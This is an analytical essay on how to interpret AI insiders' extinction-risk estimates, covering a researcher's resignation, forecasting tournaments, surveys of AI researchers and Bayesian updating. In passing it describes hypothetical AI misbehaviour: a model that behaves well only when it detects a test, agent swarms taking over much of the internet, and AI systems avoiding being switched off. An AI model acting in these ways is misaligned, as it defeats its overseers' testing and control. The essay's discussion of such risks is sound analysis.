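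Coxon does think executives exaggerate their willingness to slow down. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said at Stanford in November that the companies give "lip service" to it so that their employees don't leave. If he is right, the same executives play down their worry to the press and exaggerate their caution to their staff.

### What Coxon gave up

Economists call an act a costly signal if the sacrifice it requires would deter someone who didn't mean it. Unlike writing an alarming post, quitting a well-paid job in protest can be a costly signal, because few people would give up that much money to support a claim they thought was false.

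The story that broke the news reported in its headline that Coxon "gave up his equity", but this is true only of his Anthropic equity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees' stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, only after six. He therefore left with no Anthropic stock. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before trading began on the 19th. He has not said how much they would have been worth.

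But Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, his former employer. When Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him in November why he hadn't given it up, Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said "I like money, bro". After widespread ridicule, he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not say which ones and has never disclosed the size of the stake.

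He gave up a salary and an unknown amount of Anthropic stock, and he has promised to give away an unknown amount of OpenAI stock. The sacrifice is real, but it came with rewards. He went from obscurity to worldwide fame within a day, and he now hopes to work for a nonprofit. He also told Reich that he might go back to an AI company, which would make the sacrifice smaller.

His resignation is still good evidence that he means what he says. Suppose 1 in 50 employees who truly fear extinction would quit over it, while 1 in 1,000 of the others would quit and pretend to fear it. An employee who fears extinction would then be 20 times as likely as one who doesn't to resign and cite that fear.

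This ratio doesn't show whether the fear is justified. An employee who would be equally frightened whether the true risk was 0.1% or 10% would be just as likely to resign in either case. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller sacrificed a great deal for a false belief when they left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October.

Hubinger's decision to stay is weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own number, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. Geoffrey Hinton told Channel 4 News that the choice is between joining the company that worries most about safety, hoping it gets there first, and trying to slow everyone down. He prefers slowing down, but a sincere person could choose either.

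### A hundred worried colleagues

A warning sounds stronger when many insiders agree with it. IBTimes Australia reported that 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development. The letter was a request rather than an estimate of extinction risk, and even 1,300 matching estimates would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

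Averaging many estimates helps only to the extent that people make different errors, which tend to cancel out. Insiders read the same papers, look at the same test results and move between the same few companies. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that many colleagues now speak of "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to the Greek site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. People who share a vocabulary probably share assumptions too, and if one of those assumptions is wrong, averaging their estimates won't cancel the error.

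Suppose n people each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has the variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If m people made fully independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100/30.7, or about 3. Adding more people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r:

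| People who agree | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,300 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring the real one would require knowing how wrong each estimate was, and nobody knows that for extinction. The formula also assumes all the estimates are equally good. But for any correlation well above zero, a few people who reached their views from different evidence would add more information than another thousand employees of the same companies.

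The discount doesn't apply to Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe. Colleagues who confirm this claim are reporting their own beliefs, so a hundred confirmations are close to a hundred separate pieces of evidence that the fear is common.

### Why 5% and 10%?

Insiders nearly always give round estimates, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Amodei's 25%. Rounding is harmless in itself, because the gap between 9% and 10% is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

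Hardly any worried people put the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which is surprising because the considerations behind an estimate can vary by several orders of magnitude. Some sceptics suggest that people who say 5% often just mean "I can't rule it out", because 5% is about the smallest number people use in conversation. If so, a person who says 5% might be equally comfortable with 0.5%, and the figure would exaggerate what they believe.

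The nearest thing to data is a survey that titotal described, in which college graduates gave far lower estimates when the researchers changed the format. But the graduates were not insiders, who have usually thought about the question for much longer. Rounding can also lower the stated estimates, since someone who believes the risk is 2% may say "basically zero" to end the conversation.

Some people who say 5% do have a reason for that number. For example, they may find the experts' arguments for a high risk persuasive, then lower their estimate because those experts may mostly talk to people who agree with them. This is sensible, but the result still depends on what the experts said, so counting it as a separate opinion counts the experts twice.

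### From motive to error

None of these pressures shows that insiders are wrong. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for promoting assets you own, but people who do this are sometimes right. The investor Jim Chanos bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, so he profited from bad news about it, and he was right that its accounts were misleading. His motive was a good reason to check the accounts rather than dismiss his claim.

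A motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it false. If Anthropic's staff would warn of extinction whatever they knew, their warnings should not change a listener's estimate of the risk. Many people instead lower their estimate, as if a company's interest in saying something made it less likely to be true. The same reasoning would discredit Huang's reassurances, since Nvidia sells more chips if nobody worries.

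The net effect of these pressures is also unknown. Suppose selection doubles the typical insider's estimate, and caution in front of the press halves the number they give out. The published figure would then be about what a neutral expert believes. If selection raised estimates tenfold instead, the published figure would be five times the neutral expert's, and if selection had no effect, it would be half. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect overestimates more persuasive than the reasons to expect underestimates, and they may be right, but they haven't measured the bias in either direction.

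## How far do experts and trained forecasters agree about the risk?

One way to look for bias in insiders' estimates is to compare them with those of people who have different jobs and training. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, made the most thorough attempt in 2022, when it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting questions that resolve within about two years.

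From June to October, participants estimated the chance of catastrophe from each threat and forecast dozens of nearer-term events. They explained their reasoning, read one another's arguments and could revise their forecasts. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuading other participants.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert put this at 12%, and the median superforecaster at 2.1%.

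Individual estimates varied enormously around these medians. Seven people put the probability of human extinction from AI at exactly zero. Excluding those seven, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The AI experts' figure for extinction was 25% of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 18%. These ratios are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would leave many survivors, and they disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

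The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the experts' median extinction estimate to the superforecasters' is almost the same for both risks. The median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4, compared with 7.9 for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats.

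Much of the disagreement may therefore be about extinction in general rather than AI in particular. Perhaps specialists in a danger exaggerate it, or perhaps superforecasters, who built their records on questions where dramatic events seldom happen, underestimate the probability of extreme events.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by changing other people's. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

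The pattern also has a more charitable explanation. Evan Hubinger considers present models low-risk but superintelligence very dangerous, and someone with his views should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for later. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so events could settle few of their disagreements soon.

The format may also have prevented agreement. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads could ever change minds on such complicated questions. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Still, a better format might not have helped much. In a later study that paired concerned and sceptical participants,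 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 20-point gap narrowed by only about one point.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists worried about extinction from AI long before most people had heard of the idea. Researchers who thought the subject was silly probably would not have volunteered to spend months on it.

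Nobody could score the estimates for 2100, so the institute instead scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Sceptics can reasonably count this in their favour, because someone who predicts other people's answers well has probably understood their arguments, and may have rejected the alarming ones after considering them.

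But people often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the typical participant puts extinction at 1%. Someone who believes 0.5% might guess that the others will say 0.7%, while someone who believes 20% might guess 8%. The first guess is much closer, even if neither person knows more about AI. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts, but this is only weak evidence that they misjudged the risk.

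A commenter on the announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus had both done very well in public contests, and that both estimated AI risk to be higher than the typical superforecaster did. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

### Thirty-eight questions resolve

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of those questions were about AI progress. Three were about performance on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

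| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. The likelihood ratio shows how strongly the results favour the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, it would be

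(0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) / (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65

so what happened would be 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models improved all four. Counting them as a single outcome gives a ratio of only about 2 to 4. The right figure is somewhere in between, which is decent evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was improving.

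The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the questions about climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may therefore have done well on AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology.

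Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the algorithms, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

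The institute then checked whether participants whose short-range forecasts were more accurate gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When participants are about equally accurate, luck accounts for much of the difference in their scores, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so someone with excellent judgment about AI could have lost that advantage on questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. The result therefore doesn't show whether people with better judgment about AI tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

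Superforecasters were no more accurate than experts in this tournament, and they did worst on the AI questions. This weakens the case for preferring their 0.38% because of their proven records, as sceptics often do. People who worry about extinction can point to the experts' better forecasts of AI progress, but those forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and the experts' 3% depends on what it would do to people.

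More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it will be further evidence that superforecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress.

### What thousands of AI researchers say

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments, but respondents spend minutes on a question instead of months. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2023 it invited more than 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers.

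The survey included four questions about the worst outcomes. Each researcher saw the last question in the table below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
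| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if human-level AI exists | 5% | 9% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the similar medians make the finding robust. They do show that one unlucky phrase didn't produce the whole result. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, yet researchers gave it a higher probability. Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples this large, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

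The mean also fell to 9% in the last question, where researchers had to assume that human-level AI would exist and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should, if anything, have raised their estimates. They may have given lower ones because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

All four questions required ordinary probabilities, so the results don't show how researchers' estimates would change if they answered in the form "1 in X". That format lowered college graduates' median by a factor of 600,000. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that it might have a similar effect on AI researchers, though they expect people with mathematical training to be less susceptible. They also warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and that changes in wording can shift the answers enough to make even the averages unreliable.

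Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed extinction. A more serious problem is that the survey's question, like the term p(doom), covers both futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people survive but lose power.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. It published the results in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, and announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of the researchers it invited responded. The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across the three wordings that mention disempowerment, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

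The doubling exaggerates how much more worried AI researchers had become by the end of 2024. People like round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% already did, depending on the wording. The mean answer to the general question, which does not jump in this way, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

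It is also unclear how literally they meant these numbers. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least a sixth of them put the risk at 10% or more and still did not want AI to slow down. They may think the benefits justify the danger, or that slowing down would not reduce it. Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That study used a different sample and method, so it doesn't contradict the survey, but people who took a 10% chance of extinction literally would probably consider it their main concern.

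### Who answers

When nine in ten people don't answer a survey, those who do may be unusually worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 survey, checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried researchers may still have replied more often than unworried colleagues in the same group.

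Self-selection can have a very large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a version of the general question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the difference may come from changes to the question and from the two years of AI progress in between, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are surely more worried than most.

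AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at the chosen venues, so its sample should be much less skewed than that audience. If the XPT's AI experts had been worried only because so many of them were effective altruists, one would expect ordinary AI researchers to give much lower estimates. The survey's respondents gave higher ones, although they were also counting disempowerment.

Respondents also differ in how much they know about AI safety. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, the least concerned were the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher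 estimates.

Field's result suggests that some people who gave low estimates had never heard the argument, which makes it harder to treat every low estimate as an informed rejection of it. But the result is as ambiguous as the link between seniority and concern at Anthropic, because people who find an idea far-fetched have little reason to study it.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about AI catastrophes, but not about extinction, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end.

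The panel gave separate estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts who disagree about the danger may really be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow an early disaster, and some expected it to prompt protective laws long before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

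On smaller disasters, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. In the XPT, the two groups had disagreed about events that kill hundreds of millions of people.

The panel's figures also suggest how much superforecasters might have to raise their estimate of extinction if they underestimated the speed of AI progress. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives about 2%. This adjustment is crude, since the multiplier comes from different people and a different outcome, but it suggests that being wrong about speed explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and the most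 worried insiders.

### The estimates side by side

| Who | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
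| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |

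Two rows are directly comparable only if the outcome, the date and any condition are the same. The 10% from AI researchers in 2024 includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so it does not mean that they consider extinction three times as likely as the XPT's experts did. The panel gave its 10% on the condition that progress is rapid, and in 2025 it included economists and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists. Its figure therefore does not show that experts have become less worried since the XPT's 12%.

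News reports often put such numbers side by side anyway. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. It adds that an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction near 3%, but doesn't explain that this was the AI experts' figure or that the superforecasters' was eight times lower. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shows that $100 billion of damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

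Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for extinction by about 2036. No group in the table answered that question, but the panel's answers imply an upper limit. Human extinction caused by AI by 2036 would also count as an AI catastrophe by 2050, so a consistent expert can't consider the extinction more likely than the catastrophe. The median expert gave the catastrophe a 5% chance even if progress is rapid. The median for extinction by 2036 should therefore be at most 5% and probably much lower, so less than half of Hubinger's estimate. The panel answered before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed some minds.

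So Hubinger is well outside the typical expert view on extinction within ten years. He would not stand out among AI researchers if his estimate covered extinction or disempowerment at any time, since about half of them put that risk at 10% or more. Much of the apparent agreement between insiders and other researchers comes from leaving out the time frame and whether the estimate includes disempowerment.

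These groups include too few insiders to show what insiders as a whole believe. AI Impacts' researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in their latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 57 industry professionals among 277 experts, but many people in the AI industry have never worked at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. The company heads may be overconfident, or they may have seen something the panel hadn't.

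The nearest thing to a survey of insiders is a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, the nonprofit that recorded Neel Nanda's estimate. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, many were from safety teams, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

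## What should a listener do with a warning that is not a forecast?

Listeners can treat an insider's warning of extinction as jurors treat testimony, even though it isn't a forecast. Jurors can learn from a witness without adopting her opinion. They ask how likely she would be to say what she said if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if he were innocent.

### How far to move

Suppose Emma considers two possibilities. In a high-risk world, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within the decade. In a low-risk world, the chance is 0.1%. She gives the high-risk world a probability of 1%, so her overall estimate of extinction is

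0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

Then an insider announces that AI could kill everyone. Emma thinks she had a 60% chance of hearing such a warning if the risk is high and a 40% chance if it is low, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She updates by multiplying her odds by this ratio. Her odds of 1 to 99 become 1.5 to 99, and the probability of a high-risk world becomes

1.5 / (1.5 + 99) ≈ 1.5%

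If the insider had instead revealed something nine times as likely in a high-risk world, the result would be

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

She raises her estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.2% to about 0.25% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, without adopting the insider's own estimate in either.

How far a warning should move someone also depends on where they start:

| Probability of a high-risk world before the warning | After a warning with a ratio of 1.5 | After a warning with a ratio of 9 |
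|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |

Two people can agree on how strong a warning is as evidence and still reach very different estimates of the risk, because they started with different ones. If both think the warning multiplies the odds of extinction by nine, someone who started at 10% moves to 50%, while someone who started at 0.1% moves to about 0.9%. Neither is being gullible or ignoring the evidence.

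### General fear and specific facts

In either world, insiders would often say they are afraid of extinction. Many probably took their jobs because they were already afraid, and they had been saying so for years before September 2026. Harford found it unclear why Evan Hubinger's post in particular drew such a strong reaction. A ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for a general expression of fear, but it should be closer to 1 for a listener who already knew that insiders were afraid.

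Hubinger also reported in his post that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, mentions his estimate and the missing plan in the same sentence, but the headlines were about the estimate. Listeners can use the missing plan as evidence without trusting Hubinger's judgment about extinction. Its ratio is probably lower than 9, though, because a company could easily lack a plan in a low-risk world too, for example if superintelligence is far off or alignment will turn out to be easy. If Anthropic would lack a plan in 90% of high-risk worlds and 45% of low-risk ones, the ratio is 2 and Emma's estimate rises from 1% to about 2%.

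A ratio of 9 fits a disclosure that would be surprising if the risk were low. An insider might reveal, for instance, that the company's newest model behaves well only when it detects a test, and that no known training method has fixed this.

Such a claim could be false. Suppose the model has this flaw in 90% of high-risk worlds and 10% of low-risk ones, and that an insider who knows about it has a 50% chance of saying so in public. If nobody ever made such a thing up, Emma could use the full ratio of 9. If there is also a 5% chance that someone claims it when it isn't true, the ratio is

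(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 4.8

If the chance of a false claim is 25%, the ratio falls to 1.7, hardly better than the ratio for a general expression of fear. But colleagues and outside testers can expose a false disclosure about a model or a safety plan, which should make people more careful about inventing one.

Detail alone doesn't make a warning more informative. In September, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might control much of the internet within a year, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. The scenario is specific, but someone could imagine it whether or not the danger is real. He would have told listeners more by describing what Anthropic's models had done in tests that made him think it possible.

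Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, separated Jacob Coxon's observations from his predictions. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But Marcus called Coxon's first-hand account of the thinking inside two leading laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". This is a sensible way to treat Coxon's warning, because he was much better placed to observe how his colleagues think than to predict what will happen by the end of the decade.

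The best disclosures reduce how much a listener has to trust the insider. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire treats this calculation as the standard for AI insiders. They can't fully meet it, because they have no comparable physics, but they could publish more of the test results behind their fears.

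Repeated warnings are easy to overcount. If ten colleagues each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and Emma treated the warnings as independent, she would multiply her odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and her estimate would rise from 1% to 37%. But if the ten warnings provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, her estimate should rise to only about 3%.

Silence is also evidence, because if insiders are more likely to warn in a high-risk world, they are more likely to stay silent in a low-risk one. Emma's figures put the chance of silence at 40% in a high-risk world and 60% in a low-risk one, so hearing no warning would lower her 1% to about 0.7%. Someone who dismisses every warning because insiders would give it whatever the risk can't treat their silence as reassuring.

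### A die with three unseen sides

When an insider gives a single number, listeners have to guess how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to report the amount of evidence. Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One of these has a star and the other two are blank. He distinguishes three answers to the question of whether the next roll will be a star:

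- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one of the six sides definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides definitely don't have one, so Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- Probability is an estimate of how often a star will come up. One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or about 33%.

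Belief and Plausibility differ because we don't know what is on the unseen sides of the die. If someone showed us all six sides, the three answers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% among certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), written as the triplet [C, N, I]. The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

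Probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose two experts, Hana and Ivan, both say that the probability of catastrophe is 25%:

| Expert | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Ivan | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Hana thinks she understands the situation and has a strong but inconclusive case that catastrophe won't happen. Ivan has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker who trusts Hana has to decide whether a well-understood 25% risk is acceptable, whereas one who trusts Ivan should probably start by funding research.

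New evidence should also affect Hana and Ivan very differently. Suppose an independent study provides 50% certainty that no catastrophe will happen and leaves the rest unknown, written as [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Under Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, Hana's probability falls from 25% to 14%. Ivan's falls from 25% to 0.1% because the study outweighs everything he knew before.

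Triplets might also show what people disagree about. In the study that paired concerned and sceptical forecasters, the concerned group gave a probability 250 times as high as the sceptics did. Lohn points out that the two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. He doesn't think this happened, because the groups' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody had asked the forecasters a question that would settle it.

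### Where the triplets go wrong

Lohn's method treats witnesses differently from Emma's. In his example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury 80% Belief in his guilt but no reason to think him innocent, because the other 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless. An analyst can discount an expert in the same way. An expert's triplet of [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] if the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable.

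This is a good way to record doubts about an insider, but the formula for probability ignores them. The expert's probability was 20% before the discount, and it is still 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24), or 20%, afterwards. It would be 20% even if the expert were only 1% reliable. Emma's estimate, by contrast, barely moves when a witness is unreliable. The formula also fails when all the evidence points one way. It puts the probability of Mustard's guilt at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0), or 100%, based on a witness who is wrong or uninformative one time in five.

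Combining several experts' estimates requires further choices, which can change the result about tenfold. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the remainder for each is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the remainder is confidence that catastrophe won't happen, the combined Belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 3% under an alternative that counts conflict between experts as ignorance. These rules also assume that the experts are independent, which insiders are not. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

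He acknowledges that the combination rules can give paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", so policymakers should be as sceptical of them as they are of probabilities. Experts may be less accurate with them, since they have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He values the method mainly for communication. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

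Those questions are worth asking even if nobody calculates a triplet. The Plausibility figure needs more care, because Ivan's 99.7% would sound terrifying in a headline but mostly reflects how little he knows.

### One decision needs one set of odds

Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and update them as Emma does, object that a decision-maker can't act on a range from 0.1% to 99.7% and eventually needs a single number. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower.

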